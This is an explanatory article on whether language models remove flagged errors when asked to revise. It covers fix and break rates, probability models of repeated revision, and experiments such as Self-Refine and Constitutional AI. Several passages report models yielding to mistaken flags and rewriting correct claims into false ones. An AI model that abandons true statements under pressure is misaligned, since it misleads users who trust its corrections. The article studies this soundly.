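# Do language models actually remove flagged errors when asked to revise their output?

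## What can happen when a model is asked to fix an error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but the false sentences usually read just as smoothly. A user who spots a mistake will normally point it out and ask for a new version. Companies also automate this request with software in which one program drafts a text, another looks for errors, and the model rewrites whatever failed, often with no person reading along.

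The revised version is not always better. The model can remove the error, reword it without correcting it, replace it with a different error or leave it unchanged. It can also change sentences that nobody flagged.

### Draft, flag, revision, check

The model first writes a draft. The draft then receives a flag, a signal that a particular answer or statement is wrong. The model writes a revision using the draft and the flag as input. A person or a program then checks the revision and either accepts it or raises another flag, in which case the model revises again. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into initial response, feedback and refinement. The check should count as a separate step because many conversations end without one.

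In an ordinary chat, the user flags errors and checks the revision. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that does both automatically. GPT-5.4 first answers a question about heart disease. A smaller model, the verifier, then splits the answer into atomic claims, or single factual statements, and checks whether passages from the medical guidelines support each one. GPT-5.4 rewrites the claims that the verifier rejects, and the verifier checks the result. The loop runs up to three times and stops early if the verifier rejects nothing. Even then, the answer may contain an error that the verifier missed.

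When asked to fix an error, a chatbot often rewrites the whole passage, so it has to reproduce every sentence that should stay the same. Some systems provide editing tools, such as search-and-replace, that change only the chosen words. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that four models did somewhat worse with a basic set of tools than without them, although the researchers had expected that such tools might reduce accidental damage.

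### Where the flag comes from

When a user types "check your answer and fix any mistakes" and supplies nothing else, the model reviews and revises its own output with no new information from outside. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. External feedback is information that the model did not produce itself, such as an error message from running code, a page from a search engine, a comment from a different model or a remark from the user.

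Huang (2026) writes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that a revision's value depends on what information is available in the second pass that wasn't in the first. If a model gave the wrong year for an event because it learned the wrong year in training, it has nothing better to draw on when it revises, unless it is given a source such as an encyclopedia article. Revision can still help without outside information, for instance when two sentences of the draft contradict each other or a calculation is missing a step.

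In laboratory studies, an experimenter who knows the right answer sometimes tells the model whether its own answer was correct. This signal, called an oracle, makes revision look better than it is in practice, because the model is told an answer is wrong only when it is, and so is not prompted to change correct answers. Huang and colleagues traced several earlier reports of successful self-correction to the use of oracles. For the same reason, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats gains from external feedback as weak evidence that models can find their own mistakes.

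Flags are less dependable outside the laboratory. A user may misremember, and a verifier may misread a guideline. A flag on a correct statement is a false flag, and the model should leave the statement alone.

### Noticing, locating and producing something better

The following passage is invented for illustration:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1871, according to Edmund Harrowgate's history *The Khedive's Ditch*. It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea and has no locks.

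The canal opened in 1869. Neither Harrowgate nor his book exists. The second sentence is true.

To repair the passage unaided, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the errors in the year and the book rather than in the remark about locks, and write something better. A model may be able to do one of these without the others. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, borrow the distinction between detecting and correcting errors from psychological research on how people monitor their own thinking. They point out that a model that can generate a right answer can't necessarily find the fault in a wrong one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, similarly separated finding mistakes from correcting output, and Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tests detection, location and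 correction separately.

The wording of a flag determines how much of the correction is left to the model. "Something here is wrong" indicates only that there is an error. "The year is wrong" also locates it. "It opened in 1869" supplies the answer too, so the model only has to insert it without disturbing anything else. Success with this last kind of flag is therefore poor evidence of how the model would do with a vague complaint or no flag.

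A model can also fix an error without identifying it. If it rewrites the passage from scratch, it may replace a wrong year with the right one only because it gets the year right on some attempts and wrong on others. Researchers can account for this with a re-generation baseline, in which the model attempts the task again without the old answer or the flag.

### A wrong fact and a fabrication

The year and the book need different corrections. Replacing 1871 with 1869 makes the first part of the sentence true. The book is a fabrication, meaning invented content presented as real, so it still wouldn't exist if the model changed its title or its author's name.

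*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) builds this difference into its classification of errors. An "entity" error, such as a wrong date or name, needs one substitution, while an "invented" error needs removal. Invented errors are also harder to confirm, because a single good reference settles a date, but showing that something does not exist means looking in several places. A reviser could instead find and cite a real history of the canal, but that requires new research, and a model working from memory may supply another title that only sounds right.

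Both kinds of error can occur in one response, as they do in the canal passage, so *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors by an Arabic-language model, labels stretches of text rather than whole responses. Fabrications made up 11.1 percent of those stretches. Invented statements made up 14.1 percent of the errors Mishra and colleagues found in ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Of the 59 distinct errors that a physician confirmed for Masimov and colleagues, six, or 10.2 percent, cited a place in a guideline for something it does not contain. The categories differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but fabrications are less common than ordinary wrong facts in all three collections.

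### The fates of a flagged claim

Suppose a user flags both the year and the book. Each can meet any of six fates.

| Fate | The wrong year | The invented book |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | "opened in 1869" | A real history that gives the date takes its place |
| Deleted | The passage no longer says when the canal opened | The passage no longer names a source |
| Weakened | "opened in the second half of the nineteenth century" | "according to one historian" |
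| Reworded with the same falsehood | "welcomed its first ships in 1871" | "as Harrowgate relates in *The Khedive's Ditch*" |
| Replaced by a new error | "opened in 1867" | "according to Edmund Harrowgate's *Ships Across the Sand*", which does not exist either |
| Left unchanged | "opened in 1871" | "according to Edmund Harrowgate's history *The Khedive's Ditch*" |

Deletion fully fixes the error involving the book. Deleting the year also removes a falsehood, but the reader no longer learns when the canal opened. Weakening a claim may or may not fix the error. "The second half of the nineteenth century" is true but less specific, while "probably opened in 1871" repeats the mistake with a hedge. "According to one historian" is worse still, because it still appears to cite a source but omits the name a reader could have looked up. Masimov and colleagues call a claim that survives in a weaker,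 more defensible form "narrowed", and observe that such edits are safe but reduce content.

Rewordings and replacement errors (new falsehoods put in place of the flagged ones) are easy to miss because the text has changed where the user pointed. A user who checks only whether "1871" is gone will accept 1867, even if that is wrong too. Unchanged text is easier to spot by comparing the two drafts, and it is not rare. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions and a reviewer accepted or rejected the answers. When the model reviewed its own answers, 41 percent of rejections led to no change, compared with 14 percent when the reviewer came from a different model family.

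A model may also correct one error in a sentence and leave another. A revision might read "The Suez Canal opened in 1869, according to Edmund Harrowgate's history *The Khedive's Ditch*". The date is now correct, but the book does not exist, and the correct date makes the citation look more credible than before.

A model may also be asked to fix a statement that is true. If it correctly writes that a canal has no locks and the user insists that it does, the model may keep the sentence, make it vaguer, delete it, or give in and write something false. Masimov and colleagues found 15 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines but were rejected by the verifier and then made wrong by the rewriting. When a flag is mistaken, a model's failure to change its answer can preserve a correct one. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the self-reviewing model rejected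 18 correct answers. The revision repeated the same answer in 15 cases and gave a wrong one in the other three.

### Damage to text that nobody flagged

While correcting the year, the model may also drop the sentence about locks, or wrongly write that the canal "joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea through a series of locks", even if the user never mentioned that sentence. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a study of AI systems that research and write long reports, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the revised report follows the user's feedback but drops earlier material that the feedback did not concern. They also found that some repairs were undone in a later round. Laban and colleagues describe the damage in their tests of document editing as sparse but severe, and silent. A flag draws attention to the flagged words, so readers may well miss damage elsewhere.

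### Fix rate and break rate

Two fractions summarize what a revision did. The fix rate is the share of flagged errors that are gone afterwards and have not given way to another error:

**fix rate = flagged errors gone and not replaced by another error ÷ all flagged errors**

The break rate is the share of previously correct content that the revision makes worse:

**break rate = correct items made worse ÷ all items that were correct before**

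The canal passage makes four claims, two false (the year and the book) and two true (the seas the canal joins and its lack of locks). If a revision corrects the year but keeps the wrong book and says the canal has locks, its fix rate and break rate are both 1/2.

Under this definition, deleting a false claim counts as a fix, and so does weakening it until it is true. Adding a hedge to the false claim does not count. Neither the fix rate nor the break rate means much alone, because a model that returns its draft unchanged scores zero on both, and one that deletes the entire text scores 100 percent on both.

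Studies use measures similar to these. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compares whether answers were right before and after revision. Its recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and its harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Both rates apply to whole answers, so deleting a mistake doesn't count as a recovery unless a right answer replaces it. Chen and colleagues use a break rate to measure lost coverage. They start from a list of points that a good report should contain, take those the draft covered at least in part, and calculate the share on which the revision scores lower. Removing a true statement can therefore raise the break rate even if the revision says nothing false.

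The two rates apply to pools of different sizes, so comparing them directly can mislead. Suppose a text makes 100 statements, 90 true and 10 false, and a reader flags all ten false ones. The revision corrects eight of them, a fix rate of 80 percent, and turns nine of the true statements into false ones, a break rate of 10 percent. The text began with ten errors and now has eleven. Zhang gives the general relation for answers that are simply right or wrong:

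**change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × recovery rate) − (share initially right × harm rate)**

In this example, the net change is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.01. The fewer errors a draft has, the less damage it takes to cancel the repairs. In a text with 99 true statements and one false one, making one true statement false cancels the benefit of correcting the false one.

Net scores can hide how many errors a model corrects and how many it introduces, including for recent models. *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation matter for the recommendation drawn from it, had models review their first choices. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 choices and introduced 15 new errors, gaining one point. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and introduced 10, gaining 12 points.

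### Why a revised draft passes for a clean one

The available evidence suggests that readers often check neither first drafts nor revisions, so they may miss errors in a revision. The beginners interviewed for *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), who made charts with ChatGPT, seldom checked its output even when they said they distrusted it, and tended to react only once something looked wrong. A broken chart may look wrong, but a reader can't tell by looking whether "1867" or "1869" is the right year. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people who never learned the right answers found an AI adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

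People also trust a chatbot more when it corrects its own error than when another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk with a chatbot that made a false statement about health. The chatbot itself, an "expert" chatbot or a web page later corrected it. All three corrections reduced belief in the falsehood about equally, but people rated the self-correcting chatbot more trustworthy, at 5.59 on a seven-point scale against 4.79 and 4.76 in the other two conditions. Every correction was true, so the experiment doesn't show whether a failed correction would gain the same trust, though users who couldn't tell that it had failed would have little reason to trust the chatbot less.

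Automated systems have a similar weakness. Some use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a "refinement-aware" bias in such judges, meaning that telling the judge an answer is a refined version can change the score. The paper tested models from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently. Other systems have no judge and pass the second draft along by default. Zhang points out that when revision runs automatically and no user sees both versions, the system's rule for choosing between them decides which answer the user gets.

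## What probability and information theory predict

The formula for the change in accuracy describes a revision that has already happened. If the rates of fixing and breaking answers hold steady from one batch of questions to the next, a researcher can measure them on one batch and use the formula to predict how revision will change accuracy on another.

### The two-state model

Let *a* be the probability that a model's first answer is right, *r* the recovery rate (wrong answers made right) and *b* the harm rate (right answers made wrong). An answer is right afterwards if it was right and survived, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*), or if it was wrong and the revision fixed it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*r*. Adding these gives:

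**accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r**

Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ab*.

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is *a* = 0.90, and revision fixes a share *r* = 0.30 of its wrong answers and breaks a share *b* = 0.05 of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, revision fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones and breaks 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885, even though *r* is six times *b*. Because the model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one, *r* would have to be more than nine times *b* for accuracy to rise.

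Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how steeply this requirement climbs as first answers improve. In general *r* must exceed *b* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*):

| Accuracy before revision | *r* must be more than | If *b* = 0.05, *r* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | *b* | 0.05 |
| 75% | 3 × *b* | 0.15 |
| 90% | 9 × *b* | 0.45 |
| 95% | 19 × *b* | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 × *b* | impossible |

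Two of Zhang's results show the effect in real models. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, got 89.3 percent right at first. Revision fixed 35.0 percent of its wrong answers and broke 5.4 percent of its right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, working on school mathematics problems, also fixed 35.0 percent of its wrong answers but broke 19.1 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because only 17.4 percent of its first answers were right, which left few for revision to break.

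### Repeated revision

If *r* and *b* stay constant, each further round applies the same formula to the result of the last one. Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks cancel out, that is, when (1 − *a*)*r* = *ab*. Solving for *a* gives the level at which it settles:

**final accuracy = r ÷ (r + b)**

In the example this level is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.857. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − *r* − *b*, here 0.65, so accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.885, 0.875, 0.869 and so on. A model with the same two rates that started at 0.50 would rise to 0.625, then 0.706, and also approach 0.857. Starting accuracy determines whether revision helps or hurts, but doesn't affect the level that accuracy approaches.

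If an oracle protects every right answer, *b* is zero and the final accuracy is 100 percent for any *r* above zero.

### How well the two-state model fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations and tested them on models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They measured the two rates in a single round of revision and used them to forecast accuracy over five rounds. Their plots show forecasts close to the observed accuracy. They also started Llama3-8B with sets of answers that were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent right, and accuracy converged on the same level each time, as the equations predict. When they asked the model "Are you sure?", the predicted final accuracy on school mathematics was lower than the starting accuracy, and the observed accuracy did fall.

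This is decent support, with some gaps. Yang and colleagues judged the fit by eye and reported no average error. They ran only some of the 64 possible pairings of eight models and eight datasets, and their evidence that the rates stay constant comes from Llama3-8B alone. They also showed the model only its latest answer in each round, so earlier rounds could not directly influence later ones, whereas in an ordinary chat the model sees the whole conversation.

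Reitich measured the forecasting error using small open models. In one test, Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after seeing worked solutions by Llama 3.2, so this was revision with outside help. When all the batches of problems had the same mix of difficulty, rates measured on two batches predicted accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the third batch contained problems of a single difficulty level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Measuring separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points.

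The forecasts are off because *r* and *b* are averages over questions that differ. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Half are slips, which it fixes 60 percent of the time, and half are errors it can never fix, so the overall *r* is 0.30. Ignoring newly broken answers, 20 slips and 50 unfixable errors remain after one round, and *r* drops to 0.17 even though the model hasn't changed. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

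Real errors seem to differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that a failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had already passed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, avoid the problem by giving each question its own pair of rates. On some of the hard mathematics problems they studied, accuracy quickly settled at a high level. On others it settled with many answers still wrong, and on one it was still rising slowly after 80 rounds.

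The rates may also depend on how good the model is. Li found that GPT-3.5 and Claude, the weaker models in that comparison, corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as the stronger DeepSeek. Li's explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are deeper. If that holds generally, *r* falls as models improve, even though it needs to rise according to the table above, and revision helps only if *b* falls faster.

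### When flags are unreliable

The two-state model sends every answer back for revision. A user or verifier normally picks out particular claims, and some of those flags are false. Let *p* be the flag precision, the share of flags that fall on claims that really are wrong. Let *r* now be the chance that the model fixes a wrong claim once someone has flagged it, and *h* the chance that it ruins a correct claim that someone has flagged. On average, each flag then produces:

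**net gain per flag = pr − (1 − p)h**

The gain is positive only if *p*, the share of flags that are right, exceeds *h*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the chance that revision fixes a flagged error and *h* is the chance that it ruins a correct claim that was flagged. With *r* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.3, at least a third of the flags must be right to avoid a loss. If half are right, 100 flags lead to 30 fixes and 15 ruined claims. If a fifth are right, they lead to 12 fixes and 24 ruined claims. When everything is sent back for revision, *p* equals 1 − *a* and *h* equals *b*, which gives the two-state model. The formula leaves out any damage to claims that nobody flagged.

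Precision depends on the text as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier flags 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of correct ones. In a text with 900 correct claims and 100 wrong ones, it correctly flags 80 claims and wrongly flags 90, so *p* is 0.47. In a text with 990 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 99, so *p* drops to 0.07. With the same *r* and *h* as before, acting on the flags improves the first text but damages the second.

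Few studies measure *h* directly. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8 percent). When the request included extra material written by Mistral, it broke 100 (28 percent). This increase suggests that *h* depends heavily on what accompanies the request. Reitich did not tell the model that the programs were wrong, and an explicit false flag might do more harm.

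One remedy is to act on fewer, better flags. *ExeCRE* (2026), a method for correcting generated code, discards tests derived from reference programs that it scores as unreliable, because such tests can fail correct code. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests stricter and looser rules for models that flag their own answers, sampling nine verdicts on each answer and sending it back if any, most or all of them were "incorrect". A stricter rule should raise precision, but it also lets more errors through, so the total gain can shrink while the gain per flag grows. In that study, correction guided by the models' own verdicts broke more answers than it fixed.

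Missed errors do particular harm in loops that stop once the verifier passes a solution. Liu and colleagues analyzed a loop that accepts a solution after five consecutive passes. If the verifier passes a wrong solution 80 percent of the time, their formula gives that solution a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of passing all five checks. Unless revision fixes a rejected wrong solution more than 33 percent of the time, a loop that starts with a wrong solution will end with a wrong one at least half the time. In their experiments, a loop of this general kind solved two of nine hard problems. A loop that kept revising regardless of the verdict, followed by a majority vote over many runs, solved five.

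### Why a first answer adds no information

The two-state model takes *r* and *b* as given. Tao and colleagues offer a reason to expect little net gain when a model revises without outside help. A model produces its first answer from the question, its trained weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and some random choices of wording. The random choices have no connection to the truth. Someone who already had the question and the weights, and unlimited time to reason, would therefore learn nothing more about the right answer from seeing the model's first attempt. In the notation of information theory:

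**I(truth; first answer | question, weights) = 0**

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". The equation is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, summarizes the theorem as meaning that no amount of processing makes up for insufficient data.

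A model that revises its answer without feedback has no new information about the correct answer, because its first answer came from the same question and weights. A truthful error flag adds information by ruling out an answer. On a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options, learning that one is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third.

Tao and colleagues conclude that unaided revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer and is best understood as generating a new answer influenced by the first draft. Their experiments mostly support this. They report that no model significantly beat a fresh attempt, although their results include one small exception, a rise from 53.0 to 54.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

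However, they measured something different from what the theorem limits. Their "information gain" is the change in the log probability of a right answer, estimated from ten runs. If a model is right in five runs before revision and eight after, it gains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. They acknowledge that this is accuracy on another scale. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative. The theorem limits what an ideal reasoner could learn from the draft, but it doesn't similarly limit the accuracy of a real model that made poor use of the question the first time.

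### Computation without new information

The question "Which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633?" contains all the information needed to find the answer, 89 and 97, so an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty about it, with or without a draft. A language model can still get it wrong because it does only a limited amount of calculation before it answers, and a second pass lets it do more.

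Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which defines information by how much it helps a predictor with limited abilities. Their example is an encrypted message, which in the classical sense contains as much information as the decrypted text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. For such a reader, computation creates usable information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. A draft can similarly help a language model by setting out intermediate steps that the second pass doesn't have to work out again.

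More computation is most likely to help where checking an answer is easier than finding it. If a draft proposes 83 and 101 as the factors of a number, a single multiplication gives 8,383 and shows that they are wrong, whereas finding the right factors may take many trial divisions. A short, reliable check also keeps the model from changing right answers, so *b* stays close to zero. Repeated rounds can then fix most errors even when *r* is modest. At *r* = 0.3, only 17 percent of the wrong answers would remain after five rounds, if every error had the same chance of repair each time. An unaided model has no such check for the year the Suez Canal opened, because it can only recall the date again from the same weights.

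The evidence fits this pattern. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that unaided self-correction worked mainly on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into parts and checked separately. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, self-review removed about two-thirds of errors on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that revision is only re-generation. They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model repeatedly check and rewrite its solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without outside help. The average accuracy of a single run rose from 82.8 to 89.3 percent on the 2024 problems and from 74.4 to 83.4 percent on the 2025 ones. Fresh attempts should still average 82.8 and 74.4 percent no matter how many the model made, so re-generation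 can't explain the rise. The method takes a lot of computation, though. On one problem, 80 rounds used about ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Sometimes a very short prompt is enough to start the extra work. *Self-Correction Bench* reports that 14 models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning failed to correct an average of 64.5 percent of errors that researchers had planted in their output. Adding the word "Wait" cut those failures by 89.3 percent. The word contains no information about where the error is or what the answer should be, so the models must already have had much of what they needed to correct the errors. The measure counts only drafts that contain an error, so it gives *r* but not *b*. The same word might also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

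## Experiments in which the model must find its own errors

The first well-known experiments on self-review were encouraging. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it, and rewrote the answer using that feedback. The model repeated the last two steps up to four times, and each new prompt included the earlier drafts and feedback. The prompts also contained examples of good feedback, which named the phrase to change and suggested how to change it. The model had no special training and no outside help.

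Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own output on seven tasks. The gains were large where quality is partly a matter of taste. In conversations, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6 percent of comparisons with its first replies. GPT-4's score also rose from 15 to 45 percent on a task that asked for text using up to 30 given concepts. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 didn't improve at all.

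In mathematics, the model rarely noticed its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source identified wrong answers, the gains exceeded five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed attempts at mathematics and code optimization. In 33 percent, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 percent it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6 percent failed because the rewriting step misapplied good feedback.

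The usefulness of detailed feedback varied by task. When ChatGPT revised reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. When it revised programs to make them faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of the result didn't depend on the feedback.

### Revision without the critique

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already used critique and revision for another purpose in *Constitutional AI*, to create examples for training a less harmful assistant. They gave a model trained only to be helpful requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revised answer advised against the break-in.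 The model critiqued and revised its answer to each request four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Bai and colleagues scored the drafts with a separate model trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell, though they warn that such scores become less reliable at higher values.

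They then left out the critique and asked for a revision directly. Smaller models produced more harmful revisions without the critique, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. The large models apparently didn't need a correct critique. The request for a revision already listed what to remove, including anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".

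A later experiment also suggests that much of the improvement comes from the instruction itself. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to make its text less toxic for ten rounds. Toxicity fell and then leveled off, on average within six rounds. When they inserted an instruction to be immoral at rounds two, five and eight, a measure of toxicity taken from the model's internal activity jumped each time, despite the earlier improvement. The model seems to have followed the latest instruction more than it built on its previous repairs.

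In both *Self-Refine* and *Constitutional AI*, the second prompt could improve the answer by describing the task better than the first. Kamoi and colleagues point out that the first prompt in *Constitutional AI* didn't include a request for a harmless answer. They also found that some of the first prompts in *Self-Refine* contained examples that didn't match the task, such as ones with wrong labels.

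Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered in a task that required using all the given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include every concept, whereas the feedback step looked for missing ones. With those prompts, self-correction had raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, a later version of the same model covered 81.8 percent at the first attempt, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. This objection makes Bai and colleagues' result weak evidence that a model can find errors it was already trying to avoid, though it doesn't undermine their use of revision to create training data.

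### Reasoning without the answer key

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used questions with known answers: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and questions that required the models to combine facts from memory. They asked each model to review its answer for problems and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer.

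| Model and questions | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, combining facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, combining facts | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

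Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key and fell in every row without it. Some of the differences are small, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two sets and 100 on the third. Its drop in mathematics was 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on common sense is far too large to be due to chance, because it answered 1,221 questions.

The mathematics prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the words "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are problems. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording on two other models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. When asked to assume that their answers could be either correct or incorrect, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5 to 90.0 percent accuracy in mathematics after two rounds, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent. Asking the models to verify the answer and explain their verdict reduced accuracy the least, to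 91.0 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 41.5 percent for Llama 2.

GPT-3.5 kept 74.7 percent of its mathematics answers through both rounds. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there usually look somewhat relevant, so a request to reconsider can lead the model to switch to one of them.

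Asking several copies of a model to criticize one another didn't solve the problem. Three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds, which took nine responses per question, reached 83.0 percent accuracy in mathematics. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent. Accuracy with a single answer was 76.7 percent, so comparing the debate only with this baseline would have made it look like successful correction.

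### The conditions for a fair test

In a survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues set requirements that address these problems. An experiment on unaided correction must not use the answer key and must give the model the same information in both passes. If the model can search the web only during revision, for example, any improvement may come from the search rather than the revision. The first answer should also be the best the model can produce with a good prompt. To show that revision is worthwhile, researchers must also compare it with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as majority voting.

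Few of the early successes met these requirements. Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model, prompted to give itself feedback, reliably improved its answers across general tasks. They identified three conditions under which correction did work:

- Checking is much easier than answering, as with a list of politicians that the model can check name by name.
- A reliable outside source supplies the feedback, as when a computer runs a program and returns an error message.
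- The model has had extensive training in giving feedback. Many of the methods that trained models on written feedback used more than 100,000 examples.

In their reading, models could usually rewrite an answer when given reliable feedback but couldn't reliably produce that feedback themselves. Most of the models were from 2023 or earlier, so the general finding may not hold for newer ones, but the requirements apply to any model.

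### Separating detection from correction

Li measured the steps separately on 500 of the harder problems from the school mathematics set that Huang and colleagues had used. The models were DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, all much less capable than the models of December 2026. Li collected each model's wrong solutions and asked the model whether each one was correct. In separate tests, the model tried to correct its wrong solutions when simply asked to check each step, when given a hint about where the error was, and over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

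| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognized as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected on request | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected with a hint | 27% | 16% | 13% |
| Corrected over up to three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude recognized only a tenth of its errors but corrected more than a quarter, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognized most of its errors but corrected few. Its detection rate may overstate its ability to find errors, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that labeled every solution wrong would score 100 percent.

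The models generated the hints themselves, so many hints probably pointed to the wrong step. The hints hurt two of the three models, which agrees with Madaan and colleagues' finding that bad feedback caused most failures. The third model, DeepSeek, had far fewer errors to test. The table shows that it corrected eight of them with hints and five without, although Li writes that the hints hurt every model.

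DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors (third row), which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox." But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. Its true correction rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes the other two models' results.

Even if the difference is real, stronger models may not be worse at correcting errors. As an invented example, suppose two equally skilled models each fix 36 of every 120 mistakes on easier problems and 5 of every 30 on hard ones. The weaker model makes 120 mistakes on easier problems and 30 on hard ones, so it fixes 41 of 150, or 27 percent. The stronger model makes only the 30 mistakes on hard problems, so it fixes 5 of 30, or 17 percent. Li's result could therefore occur without any difference in skill.

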